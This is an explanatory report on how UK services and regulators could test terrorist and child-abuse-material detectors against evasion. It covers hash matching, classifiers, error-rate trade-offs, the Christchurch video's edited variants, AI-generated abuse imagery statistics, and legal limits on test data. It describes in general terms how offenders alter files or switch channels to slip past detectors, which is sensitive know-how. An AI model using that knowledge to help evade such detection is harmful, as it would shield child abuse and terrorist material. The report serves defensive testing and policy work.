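# Testing detectors of terrorist and child abuse material against evasion

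## How the detectors work and how offenders adapt

Online services use automated detectors to find terrorist material and child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in uploaded images, videos and text. Some detectors compare each upload with a list of files already judged illegal. Others are trained models that estimate how likely a file is to be illegal, even if nobody has reviewed it. Some offenders alter what they post or make new material so that detectors miss it, which engineers call evasion. It is hard to establish how well a detector withstands evasion, partly because the material needed for testing is itself illegal and partly because offenders can change their behaviour once the detector is in use.

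CSAM usually refers to images and videos. UK law has a wider category, child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content, which also includes text. *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), from the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, lists grooming and possessing a paedophile manual among the CSEA offences. In November 2026, Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2026) recommended that certain services check uploads against lists of known terrorist material. It also extended an existing recommendation on known CSAM to more services and added a recommendation to use technology that can find previously unidentified CSAM. The minister responsible put the measures before Parliament the same day (Murray, 2026, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*). Ofcom can also issue a Technology Notice ordering an individual service to use an accredited detector.

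### Matching known files

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of digits, called the file's hash. The same file always produces the same hash, so a service can detect known illegal files without storing them. It computes the hash of each upload and looks for it on a list of the illegal files' hashes, a method called hash matching.

Cryptographic hashes have to match exactly. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) explains that changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. False alarms are very rare, because a match is close to proof that two files are identical. But any change to a file breaks the match, including the resizing that an app may apply to a photo without its owner noticing.

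A perceptual hash is a fingerprint of an image that changes only slightly when the image changes slightly. In Ofcom's simplified example, the algorithm converts the image to grey, shrinks it and divides it into a five-by-five grid. Each square gets a 1 if it is brighter than the average of all the squares, or a 0 if it is darker. A slightly compressed copy of the image will produce the same 25-digit string or nearly the same one.

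"Nearly" needs a number. One common measure of distance is the share of digits that differ. If an upload's hash differs from a listed hash in 2 places out of 25, the distance is 0.08; if it differs in 6, the distance is 0.24. The operator picks a threshold, say 0.10, and the detector flags the closer upload and lets the other one pass. In symbols, with hash function h, distance d, threshold ε and a list D of known hashes, the detector flags an upload x when

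d(h(x), h′) ≤ ε for at least one h′ in D.

The functions in real use are longer and more elaborate, but the matching decision works the same way. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed in 2009, is one of the oldest, and its video version breaks a video into frames and hashes each frame. Exact (cryptographic) hashing remains a fallback. In a passage on intimate images, the UK government's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* call for perceptual matching, with cryptographic hashes used for video only where the provider's list does not support perceptual ones.

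Perceptual hashing has two important limits. First, it compares whole pictures without identifying what they show. Ofcom gives the example that two very different photos of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar photos of different hamburgers may. Second, it can only detect files that someone has already found and added to a list. Farid's *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* presents the technique as a way to limit redistribution. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a hotline that assesses reports of child sexual abuse imagery, added 317,101 images and videos to its hash list in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Services relying on that list could not have matched any of them before they were added.

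A service also can't easily replace a weak hash function with a stronger one. Ofcom knew of no way to convert an existing list of hashes to a new function, so the operator would probably have to rebuild the list from the original files, which may be illegal to keep.

### Scoring unknown files

A classifier scores uploads without using the list. To build one, developers collect many examples, people label each one illegal or lawful, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores separate the two groups as well as possible. The finished model gives each upload a score, for instance between 0 and 1. If the score reaches the threshold, the detector flags the item, and the service then blocks it or sends it to a human moderator.

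With a classifier, a service can find an abuse image on the first day it circulates. But a classifier does badly on kinds of illegal content that were scarce in its training examples, and it makes many of its mistakes on lawful content that shares features with the illegal kind, such as adult pornography or news footage of an attack. It also gives the moderator only a high score to go on, whereas a hash match identifies a known file that somebody has already assessed.

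### Two error rates and one threshold

Any detector can fail by missing illegal items or by flagging lawful ones. Take an invented test with 1,000 illegal items and 100,000 lawful items:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal items | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Lawful items | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of illegal items that the detector flags. If it flags 900 out of 1,000, the rate is 90%. The false positive rate is the share of lawful items that it wrongly flags. If it flags 500 out of 100,000, the rate is 0.5%. Both rates are needed to describe a detector. Accuracy, the share of all items that the detector gets right, is 99.4% in this example, but a detector that never flags anything would score 99.0%.

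Now suppose the operator loosens the threshold, which means acting on lower scores for a classifier and accepting larger distances for hash matching. The detector might then flag 950 of the illegal items and 2,000 of the lawful ones. The detection rate has risen to 95% and the false positive rate to 2%, so the operator catches 50 more illegal items but gets 1,500 more false alarms. Some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable as long as the scores of the two groups overlap. If an abuse image and a holiday photo both score 0.6, any threshold that flags the first also flags the second. A ROC curve plots the two rates against each other for all possible thresholds. Changing the threshold moves the detector along its curve, and getting a better curve requires a better detector.

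An alteration evades detection if it moves an illegal item's score into the range where lawful items sit, or moves its hash beyond the permitted distance from the original's. The operator can loosen the threshold to catch more altered items, but the detector will then wrongly flag more lawful users' content.

False alarms make up a larger share of flagged items on a real service than in the table, because illegal items are much rarer there. If 100 out of 10 million uploads were illegal, a detector with the table's rates would flag 90 of them, plus about 50,000 lawful ones. Someone has to review the flagged items, or the service will penalise people who did nothing wrong. In its *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review*, which concerns intimate images, Ofcom therefore asks providers deciding how much perceptual matching output people should check to consider whether they have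 set the matching to favour recall.

### Four categories of evasion

Altered copies of known files challenge hash matching most directly. The offender alters a file whose hash is on the list, aiming to make the new hash too different from the listed one to match. Any alteration defeats an exact hash, while a perceptual hash tolerates small ones, though how large and how deliberate an alteration it can withstand is disputed. A classifier may still detect the copy because it doesn't rely on the list, but alteration can lower its score too.

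Newly made material gets past every hash list because no listed file resembles it, so only classifiers can detect it. New material has always existed, but image generators have made it easy to produce. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) gives a total of 8,029 for 2025, counting both the images and the videos that its analysts judged to be realistic AI-made abuse material. Videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, according to Fortune's *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM*. In October 2026 IWF (2026) announced that it had found more AI-generated images in half a year than in all of 2025, and Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives the counts as 6,310 and 4,512. These counts cover only what one hotline found, so part of the rise could come from where its analysts looked, though that effect would have to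 be large to explain the increase in videos.

Most people who generate such images are probably not thinking about detectors, but the effect on a hash list is the same as if they were trying to evade it. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* mentions creators who produce large sets of images of the same child. Listing one image from a set does not help detect the others unless they look nearly identical to it. How well a classifier detects new images depends on how closely they resemble its training data.

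Coded or indirect language is the equivalent problem in text. The simplest text detector is keyword matching, which compares messages with words and phrases already linked to an offence. Like a hash list, it misses anything that is not on the list. Adding more terms, including ordinary words that offenders use as code, quickly raises the false positive rate. A text classifier does better because it can use the surrounding words, but only until usage moves away from its training examples.

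Offenders can evade a detector that covers only one service or format by moving to another. Image hashing, for example, cannot match a post that contains a link instead of an image. Ofcom lists peer-to-peer networks, the dark web, social media, e-mail, messaging apps and chat rooms among the channels for CSAM, and cites research on large communities that shared millions of items through hyperlinks. Even a detector that works perfectly on one service can miss material held on another. Better matching does not solve this problem, but lists shared between services and lists of web addresses help.

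### The Christchurch video

The best-documented case of altered copies at scale is the video of a terrorist attack. On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack on Facebook Live. Facebook counted fewer than 200 views during the broadcast and about 4,000 in total before it removed the original. By then a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site.

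Facebook reported removing about 1.5 million videos in the first 24 hours, including more than 1.2 million that it blocked at upload (Sonderby, 2019, *Update on New Zealand*). It removed the remaining 300,000 or so copies only after they had been posted (Rosen, 2019, *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*).

So of the copies Facebook found in those 24 hours, it stopped roughly four in five before anyone could see them. Its true detection rate was at most about 80%, and possibly a good deal lower, because the total leaves out every copy it did not find. According to Scoop's *Facebook reports removing millions of Christchurch mosque shooting posts*, Facebook had removed 4.5 million pieces of content by the end of September, 97% of them before any user reported them. That percentage also leaves out anything Facebook did not remove, and the count includes material other than the video,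 such as news stills.

The matching failed because the copies varied so much. Facebook found and blocked more than 800 visually distinct variants, and Sonderby says that it shared more than 800 with other companies through the database of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body. Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, later spoke of 900 edited versions, according to Pacific Media Watch. Dividing 1.5 million removals by 800 variants gives an average of nearly 1,900 copies each, though this is very rough because the two counts may not cover the same hours. This is a decent argument for hash matching even when it misses some copies, since each variant that a moderator finds and lists can stop a great many repeats. Facebook also began matching the soundtrack, which caught copies whose pictures had changed too much for its image systems.

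The classifiers missed the original broadcast. Rosen attributed this to a lack of training examples, since such a system needs many thousands and footage of this kind is rare. Live streams of video games also made detection harder because they can look similar. If the system had flagged thousands of them, moderators might have missed the real attack.

### When the file does not settle the question

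Context matters more in identifying terrorist material than in identifying CSAM. Making, showing, distributing or possessing an indecent image of a child is an offence in the UK, largely regardless of the poster's opinion of the image. The terrorism offences include encouraging terrorism, disseminating terrorist publications and supporting banned organisations, and Ofcom notes that general definitions of terrorism are likely to depend on the purpose behind an action. A recruiter, a reporter and a war-crimes investigator can all post the same clip with the same hash, so a hash match can't show why it was posted.

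Rosen writes that some people shared the Christchurch video to promote the killer, and others out of curiosity or to denounce the violence. Facebook banned the footage whatever the reason for sharing it, even in news reports. This made the detector's job much simpler, but it also meant removing news images that Facebook's rules would ordinarily have allowed. A company can do that for one atrocity, but it would be a strange policy for all footage of political violence.

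Testers can fill in the table of counts above only if someone can say which row each item belongs in. Trained analysts can do this for most known CSAM, but two careful reviewers may disagree about terrorist material, and the detection rate then depends partly on whose labels the tester used. At a workshop whose findings Ofcom published, some participants said that terrorism content may be harder to identify without context than certain types of CSEA content, and that false detection could undermine religious expression. Some CSEA content is also hard to identify, such as grooming. Participants noted that finding it may mean analysing a conversation as it develops, in which no single message need be illegal.

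### Accident, drift and intent

Rosen attributes the 800 variants to two groups. A core of bad actors kept uploading versions edited to get past Facebook's detection. A much broader group unintentionally made the video harder to match by sharing second-hand recordings, and websites re-cut it to attract visitors. Both groups' versions reach the detector as a known video with an unfamiliar hash, but they are very different test conditions.

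Ordinary robustness is a detector's ability to cope with normal handling, such as compression, format conversion, poor quality or a small logo in the corner. Ofcom says that perceptual hashes are generally considered to excel at this. Drift is a change over time in what people post, which lowers a detector's performance without anyone trying to evade it. Slang changes, games become more realistic, and lawful AI-generated pictures become common, so a classifier trained three years ago is now scoring material that differs from its training data. Services can find drift by measuring performance again on recent material. Deliberate evasion differs from both because the changes depend on the detector, as somebody wants the item to get through and will keep whatever changes work.

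A good score on compressed and resized files is poor evidence that a detector resists evasion. Suppose a detector catches 99% of copies that have been through ordinary handling. People who are just sharing files will keep making roughly the same mix of changes, so the detector will probably catch about 99% of their copies next month too. Offenders trying to evade the detector make a different mix of changes. If each of 100 attempts had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success would be 63%, and others would then copy the version that got through. Resistance to evasion therefore depends on the worst change a motivated person can find, which a test of typical changes may not include.

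Poor test results are much more likely than good ones to hold in real use. A detector that fails to recognize files after routine compression in a test will also miss them when an offender compresses them.

The evidence that perceptual hashing withstands deliberate changes is weaker than its everyday record suggests. Researchers have shown that an image can be carefully altered so that it no longer matches but still looks the same to a person, and Ofcom reports that experts think hash functions still need to be made more resistant. In 2022 it also found little evidence on whether laboratory attacks would scale to real services. Christchurch does not settle this, because Facebook never said how many of the 300,000 late removals came from people trying to evade its systems and how many from people who had simply filmed a television with a phone.

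## Stating what the detector must withstand

A tester can't check a seller's claim that a detector is "robust" unless the seller says what it is robust to. Hash matching, for example, handles compressed copies of known images well but misses new images, and a buyer can't tell from the word "robust" which of the two the seller meant.

Cryptographers can sometimes prove that a system is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current taxonomy of attacks on AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no proofs of that strength. Engineers adopt most defences because they appear to work, and a new kind of attack may defeat them. The evidence for a detector's robustness therefore comes from testing it against particular threats and doesn't extend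 far beyond them, so the seller has to write those threats down before testing.

### The parts of a testable claim

A testable claim has seven parts: the content it covers, the categories of evasion, what the offender knows about the detector, how many attempts the offender can make, what must survive an alteration for the item still to be harmful, the threshold, and the detection rate that the seller promises. Write D(a, K, n, t) for the share of illegal items that an offender fails to get past the detector, using evasion category a, knowledge K and up to n attempts per item, when the operator has set threshold t. The claim is then

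D(a, K, n, t) ≥ r for every category a that the claim covers, and F(t) ≤ f,

where r is the promised detection rate, F(t) is the false positive rate at the same threshold and f is a ceiling on it. Without the ceiling, the seller could reach any detection rate by loosening the threshold. NIST's taxonomy offers no help in choosing r, because Vassilev and colleagues leave the acceptable level of risk to whoever uses the system.

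The requirement says "for every category" so that the seller cannot average results across categories. Suppose a detector catches 98% of the 900 altered copies in a test and 20% of the 100 new images. Its overall rate is 90.2%, so the seller could truthfully advertise 90% even though the detector misses four out of five new images.

The number of attempts matters just as much. If a detector flags 95% of single attempts and the attempts are independent, an offender who makes up to ten attempts at each item will get about 40% of items through, so D is only about 60%. To keep D at 90%, the detector would have to flag about 99% of single attempts. An offender who learns from each failure should get more items through than independent attempts would.

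The seller has to describe precisely what content the detector covers. UK law covers indecent photographs and "pseudo-photographs" of children, and a separate offence covers images that are not photorealistic, such as cartoons, according to IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026). A detector trained on photographs may well miss the cartoons. For terrorist material, the seller also has to say which definition it uses. In response to an Ofcom consultation, Google said that providers and jurisdictions define such material differently, and another respondent complained of a lack of standard definitions and hash databases. A third respondent pointed out that a classifier built to find sexual extortion may label a request for CSAM as benign. A buyer who thought they had bought a CSEA detector would consider this a miss, even though the classifier was working as its developer intended.

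The part that sellers most often leave out is the survival condition, which states what must still be true of an item for a miss to count as evasion. If a tester turns an abuse image into a grey rectangle, the detector won't flag it, and that shouldn't count as a failure. But the condition can also be too strict. Vassilev and colleagues describe evasion as making an item that is similar to the original, for example by some measure of distance, but that the model gets wrong. Offenders don't need that similarity. A shaky recording of the Christchurch video playing on a television differs greatly from the original file but still shows the murders, and a newly generated image has no original to resemble. A better condition for CSAM is that a trained analyst would still judge the item illegal. For attack footage, it might be that a moderator would still recognise the attack.

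### What the offender knows

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it, but may have what they call query access, the ability to submit items and see the results. Gray-box attacks fall in between. For detectors, it helps to split the black-box case by whether the attacker can see what the service blocks, because an offender who can is much better placed than one who can't.

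| Level of knowledge | What the offender can do | NIST's term |
|---|---|---|
| None | Post items without learning how the detector scored them | Black-box, no query access |
| Observes outcomes | Post items and see which ones the service blocks | Black-box, with query access |
| Holds a copy | Run the detector in private | Gray-box, or white-box if the offender also has the training data and design details |

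Most offenders on an ordinary platform can observe outcomes at least roughly, since they can see whether a post stays up. A claim that assumes the attacker has no knowledge therefore needs a reason, such as a service that delays its decisions or hides them from the uploader. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical and say white-box analysis is mainly for testing against the worst case. A seller could fairly cite this to argue that a white-box test is too harsh for a detector on a guarded server. But attackers can learn more after the sale. Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy includes model extraction, in which an attacker uses access to a model to learn how it works, and a detector licensed to many companies could leak from any of them.

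A detector on users' devices needs the stronger assumption from the start. End-to-end encryption leaves a message readable only on the devices at either end, so a service that wants to check images has to do so before the sender's device encrypts them. IWF's *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse Imagery in E2EE Environments* promotes this approach, which it calls upload prevention. But anyone who installs the app then has at least the part of the detector that runs on the phone. On a server, the operator can limit uploads, suspend accounts and investigate a user who keeps sending near-misses. Someone who runs a copy at home avoids these controls and can make an effectively unlimited number of attempts.

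The developer can make the copy harder to extract or read, which may help for a while. If the promised rate depends on this protection, the claim should include that condition. In responses to Ofcom's consultation, campaigners warned of hash inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs an image from its hash. That risk is more serious if the list is stored on the phone. Another respondent asked how assessors would treat older and cheaper devices, on which a detector may work less well. A rate measured on a server or on this year's best phone may not hold on those devices.

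### Finding out which categories matter

A tester needs to know what offenders do within each of the four broad categories of evasion (altered copies, new material, coded language and moving elsewhere). The best evidence comes from organisations that handle cases. IWF analysts search for material themselves as well as acting on public reports. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, the US channel through which platforms report suspected abuse. Europol supports police investigations across borders. For terrorist material, the sources include Tech Against Terrorism, which monitors how terrorists use the internet, and GIFCT, whose shared database received the 800 variants of the Christchurch video. Testers could use a list of variants like that, with little change, as the specification for altered copies.

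These sources show that a category of evasion exists much more reliably than they show how common it is. Platforms can report only what their detectors, moderators or users find, so their reports will omit any form of evasion that works perfectly. A tester who chose categories from platform reports alone would tend to leave out the same evasions that existing detectors miss.

Such a gap can be large for AI-generated material. NCMEC staff classed more than 158,000 images and videos in CyberTipline reports from 2023 to 2025 as AI-generated. The platforms labelled just over 11,000 that way, although the reporting form had included an option for it since October 2023. This suggests that platforms often don't know what kind of material they have found. It doesn't measure missed detections, because the platforms did report these files.

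The IWF's analysts record an item as AI-generated only if its source or metadata indicates this, so the IWF warns that the true number may be higher. The IWF also can't see most of what offenders share over encrypted networks or keep on their own devices.

### The figures on AI-generated material

The IWF handled 312,030 confirmed reports of abuse imagery in 2025 (The Star, *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025*, 2026). Of that year's reports, 491 contained realistic AI-generated material, up from 193 in 2024 (The Independent, *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%*, 2026). That is about one report in 635, though the share has probably risen since, given the IWF's higher counts for early 2026.

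NCMEC counted 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. But 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon's AI services and contained no actionable information. The remaining 400,000 or so are still about six times the 2024 figure. They also seem to be the basis for a widely reported rise of more than 8,400%, since an increase from 4,700 to 400,000 is almost exactly that percentage. IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026) attributes the figure to the research group Childlight. The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025 (NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026)), so AI-linked reports excluding Amazon's were about 2% of the total.

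"Linked to AI" is also a loose label. In NCMEC's breakdown, more than 200,000 reports lacked enough information to show how anyone had used AI. In more than 145,000 others, users had AI engage with or alter an existing abuse file.

If one item in 635 is new AI-generated material and a hash-matching detector misses all of it, the overall detection rate falls by less than 0.2 percentage points. That is a fair description of last year's reports but poor evidence about evasion, because an offender who wants to avoid a hash list can choose to post only new material, and the detection rate for that offender is close to zero.

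Some offenders already work this way, whatever their motives. In February 2025, Europol supported an operation across 19 countries against a group that distributed wholly AI-generated CSAM. According to the IWF, the operation identified 273 suspects and led to 25 arrests.

A claim based on hash matching alone can therefore cover copies of listed files, but it should explicitly exclude new material. Sellers should be especially careful with the phrase "known victims". IWF describes new AI-generated images of survivors whose original abuse images have circulated for years. Its analysts can sometimes tell that an image is synthetic only because they know the child and know that the scene never happened. The hash list contains the old images of these survivors but not the new ones. AI edits of listed images fall between copies and new material, so a test needs both light and heavy edits.

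Children are also reporting fake sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026, Report Remove, a UK service for under-18s, received 420 reports of images that the child believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Not all of these involved AI, but a newly faked image counts as new material however it was made.

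None of these figures covers terrorist use of generative AI, and any count of it would be complicated by the disagreement over definitions. A claim based only on hash matching should exclude newly generated propaganda for the same reason it should exclude new CSAM. A seller who includes such images in a claim should state which definition was used and which cases the test examples came from.

### Rewriting "robust to manipulation"

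Suppose a company sells an image detector that combines hash matching with a classifier, and its brochure describes the product as "robust to manipulation". A full version of the claim might read as follows, with invented numbers:

> The detector runs on the service's servers at the threshold supplied. The claim covers photographs and photorealistic images that UK law treats as indecent images of children, but not video, text, drawings or links. The detector stops at least 90% of altered copies of images on the IWF hash list of 1 November 2026, and at least 90% of new images that are on no list, including AI-generated ones. The offender has ten attempts per image, can see whether the service blocks each one, and has no copy of the detector. An image counts as stopped only if the detector flags every attempt. An altered image counts only if a trained analyst would still judge it illegal. At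 the same threshold, the detector wrongly flags at most 1 in 10,000 lawful images.

This claim is long for a brochure, but a tester could now prove it wrong. The buyer then needs to ask where each condition came from.

The limit of ten attempts looks the weakest. It may reflect what one account can do before the service suspends it, but offenders can open other accounts. They also pool knowledge. IWF describes forum threads, viewed tens of thousands of times, for sharing image-generation models, and people who share models could also share what gets past a detector. With 100 attempts instead of ten, the detector would need to flag about 99.9% of single attempts to keep the same 90%. A buyer should ask for the rate at several limits.

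The assumption "has no copy of the detector" is also worth asking about directly. If the company supplies the same model inside another customer's phone app, the assumption is false for every customer, including those who run the model on servers.

The buyer should ask when and how the company obtained its test examples of new images. According to the IWF, early AI-generated abuse images tended to look airbrushed and evenly lit, whereas current ones increasingly resemble amateur photographs, sometimes apparently on purpose. A classifier that relies on the airbrushed look could score well on images from 2023 and badly on this year's. The UK's National Crime Agency told Ofcom that testing should be effective on real, synthetic, partly synthetic and indeterminate images. Separate rates for those groups would expose the problem.

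The false positive ceiling depends on which lawful images the company used to measure it. A rate of 1 in 10,000 means 1,000 wrongly flagged images in every 10 million lawful uploads, which a large service might be able to review. But if the company measured that rate on landscapes and pets, the rate for adult pornography or family beach photos could be many times higher.

Excluding video matters because videos made up 43% of the AI-generated items that the IWF counted in 2025. Unless the buyer already has another tool for video, this is a bigger gap than any in the detailed terms about thresholds. The requirement for an analyst's judgement is reasonable, provided that the analysts don't work for the seller.

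### Common faults

Developers are most often tempted to limit the scope to what the detector already does well. For example, a developer might test eight kinds of alteration, find that the detector does badly on two, and publish accurate numbers for "six common alterations". A buyer can guard against this by asking whether the developer set the scope before seeing the results, and by requesting the results for anything left out. Low prevalence is a weak reason to leave out a category, since offenders may move to it precisely because detectors ignore it.

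Some sellers quote a detection rate from one threshold and a false positive rate from another, but the detector can't achieve both at once. Others don't say when they ran the test. Hash lists grow, image generators improve and offenders change their methods, so a claim should include the date of the test and a date by which the seller will repeat it. The National Crime Agency asked Ofcom for technology that can adapt as offenders' methods change.

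A narrow scope is acceptable if the seller is open about it. If a hash-matching company promises to detect 95% of altered copies of listed images but promises nothing for new images, the buyer can tell that they need another tool for the new ones.

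## Building a lawful test set

The hypothetical company claims that its detector catches at least 90% of altered copies and 90% of new images. Testing this means running the detector on a large number of abuse images and counting the misses. The company can't lawfully do this, because almost nobody in the UK is allowed to possess such images. Most developers therefore never see the material their detectors have to find, and must either rely on someone legally allowed to hold it or test on something else.

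### Who may hold the material

The *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), written for Ofcom by the consultancy PUBLIC, sets out the law on indecent images of children. The offences come from the Protection of Children Act 1978 and the Criminal Justice Act 1988, and the courts interpret "making" an indecent image broadly. In a 2000 case, judges held that it includes downloading or saving a file, or opening one if the device then stores a temporary copy. A developer who opened an abuse image to find out why a classifier had missed it could therefore be guilty of making one.

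The police and designated safeguarding bodies have statutory defences. Section 214 of the Online Safety Act 2023 adds one for Ofcom and those working for or assisting it, who may "make" child abuse images when their online safety work strictly requires it. It doesn't cover possession or distribution, for which they would need to show a legitimate reason. A company that builds a detector on its own initiative isn't covered by section 214. PUBLIC expected the section to add few potential testers, because not many organisations could handle the material securely enough.

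One respondent told Ofcom that the lack of data, particularly for CSEA content, was a significant barrier to building new tools or improving old ones. Ofcom accepted that developers have this difficulty, and its sample questions for companies seeking accreditation allow for an applicant with no access to the data behind its own detector. The UK government launched a project on the problem in January 2021, and its later review confirmed that online safety companies still face major data challenges. The companies' priority has shifted from getting more data to getting well-labelled data that reflects real use.

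Terrorist material has fewer specific restrictions than CSEA content, so developers can more easily get permission to use it. Testers still need legal defences and safeguards, but PUBLIC saw more freedom over where they could keep the data and who could use it. The harder problem is assembling a good collection. UK authorities and their legal partners already maintain secure databases of CSEA content, but for terrorism PUBLIC found only scattered sources, such as hash databases run by industry groups, and knew of no standard or government-backed collection. Some of the material in these sources may not count as terrorism under UK law, so developers can be less confident that its labels are right.

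### What the Crime and Policing Act 2026 changes

The UK recently legislated to let AI companies test for CSAM, but the change concerns systems that generate images. The Home Office explained in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that the existing law blocked companies from testing whether an AI model could produce CSAM, or exposed them to significant legal risk for doing so. Developers couldn't tell when their safeguards had failed or whether a fix had worked.

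Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows the Secretary of State to create defences for authorised testers who investigate whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or test whether it could be used that way. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* says ministers could authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF, and the memorandum also lists staff of the Home Office and other departments. Authorisations can carry conditions and fees, and the regulations may make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that the government also planned a group of experts in AI and child safety to oversee the work, including by preventing leaks and supporting researchers whom the testing might distress.

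The section came into force on 29 June 2026, but it protects testers only once the minister has made regulations, with Parliament's approval, and then authorised each tester. A related offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to create abuse images still had no start date in August 2026. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes how the minister could use the section to let an organisation possess such a tool to find out what it can do.

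None of this covers testing how well a detector finds abuse images, because a detector doesn't create them. Section 111 extends to activities "in connection with" the testing, so a tester could perhaps use a detector to sort a generator's output. Keeping that output to measure the accuracy of detectors seems to be a different purpose, and would need another legal basis such as section 214. The list of offences the new defence can cover also contains no terrorism offences, although the minister can amend it.

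### Testing when the developer can't see the images

The most direct option is for the police or an authorised hotline such as the IWF to run the test on material they already hold. The items are real and trained analysts have labelled them, so the test measures the detection rate for that collection. The rate may differ on a particular service, because a hotline's collection consists of what its analysts and the public found. The hotline can check whether the source affects the rate by scoring items from each source separately. If the detector catches 92% of publicly reported images and 75% of those the analysts found, the overall rate depends heavily on the mix, and the buyer needs both figures. The hotline also has to describe the misses by type, since the developer can't look at them.

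Alternatively, the developer can send the detector to the data, packaged to run on a secure machine where the images are stored. This gives equally direct evidence if the installed copy behaves like the one in service. An older model file or a different way of resizing images could change the scores, so the developer can run both copies on the same 10,000 lawful images and compare the scores for each image. Companies that PUBLIC interviewed wanted the right to make minor fixes or ask for a retest if the test set-up had caused an anomaly. That seems fair, as long as they don't use the retest to tune the detector to the test.

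Hashes alone are enough for part of a hash-matching test. A tester can hash a million lawful images, compare them with the real list and count the matches, which gives the false positive rate for those images without anyone opening an illegal file. The detection rate is harder to measure, because editing a hash doesn't show how altering the image would change it. But an authorised body could alter the listed images, hash the results and give the tester only the hashes. The tester would then calculate how many fall within the matching threshold. To check that their software produces identical hashes, both sides should hash the same lawful images. The authorised body should also run a sample through the whole system, since comparing hashes wouldn't reveal a fault in the upload process. Hashes can't be used to test a classifier, which needs the image itself.

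Videntifier, a hash-matching company, asked Ofcom either to make suppliers report results against named industry databases or to give suppliers a standard test database. Ofcom replied that it would have no easy way to know whether suppliers had run such tests honestly or had used processing that artificially improved the results. The same objection applies to any test that a supplier runs alone.

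Lawful stand-in images work better for testing hash matching than for testing classifiers. Because a perceptual hash doesn't depend on what a picture shows, a tester can learn a lot by altering ordinary photos and measuring how much their hashes change. The stand-ins should resemble the real images in resolution, lighting and compression. Testers can't use AI-generated abuse images instead, because realistic ones are also illegal.

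A CSAM classifier shouldn't flag lawful images at all, so its detection rate on them means nothing. The developer can instead train a classifier of the same design on a lawful task, such as finding adult pornography, and measure how many altered items it still catches. That is evidence about the design, but the CSAM version may have learned to rely on quite different features. To find out how far the result carries over, an authorised body would have to test several pairs of classifiers, each on its own task. Suppose it got these invented results for altered items:

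| Design | Detection rate on lawful task | Detection rate on real CSAM | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 91% | 5 points |
| B | 94% | 88% | 6 points |
| C | 93% | 62% | 31 points |

Subtracting about six points from the stand-in result gives a decent estimate for designs A and B, but design C shows that the same correction could be badly wrong for other designs. If the gap stayed small across many designs and every category of evasion, a stand-in test would be useful for routine checks between tests on real material. The authorised body would have to repeat the comparison when the designs or the material changed.

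Developers can also test component skills separately. A system might flag an image if one model finds sexual content and another judges that the person is a child. The developer can test the sexual-content model on adult pornography and the age model on ordinary family photos. If they scored 95% and 90%, and those rates held on abuse images, the combined detection rate would be between 85% and 90%, depending on how much their failures overlapped. For component rates p and q, the combined rate is at least p + q − 1 and at most the smaller of p and q.

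This estimate is weak because it assumes that both rates hold on real abuse images. An age model that does well on clear, front-facing portraits may do much worse when a face is turned away or out of frame, and then even the 85% is too optimistic. An authorised body has to check this by running each component, and the full system, on a sample of real material. Component tests are much better at finding faults than at predicting performance on real material. If the age model can't recognise teenagers in good family photos, the developer can work on that before asking anyone for access to illegal images. Some classifiers, though, produce a single score and have no separate components to test.

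### Where to keep the data and run the detector

PUBLIC based its study on 24 interviews, seven survey responses and published documents. It found no single organisation able to run a whole accreditation scheme, mainly because independent testing requires both CSEA and terrorism data and a secure place to use them. Ofcom could hold all the test data itself, leave all of it to outside partners, or keep the lawful part and have partners hold the illegal part. PUBLIC thought such a split might be the most practical option at scale.

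UK law doesn't prohibit keeping CSEA content in the cloud, but PUBLIC thought it would require exceptional safeguards, including tightly restricted access, full audit records, strong encryption and clear rules on deletion. Many of the people it consulted preferred to keep it on machines on the tester's own premises, where the legal position is clearer and the tester has direct control. Some also wanted the data to stay in the UK to avoid conflicts with foreign law.

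PUBLIC describes three ways of bringing detectors and data together:

- In the outsourced model, a third party manages the test environment and does the testing. This needs less infrastructure at Ofcom but makes oversight harder.
- In the endpoint model, developers reach the test data through a secure connection and run the detector on their own systems. This is closest to real deployment.
- In the managed model, Ofcom hosts the environment and runs every test itself, which gives it the most control and costs more to set up and run.

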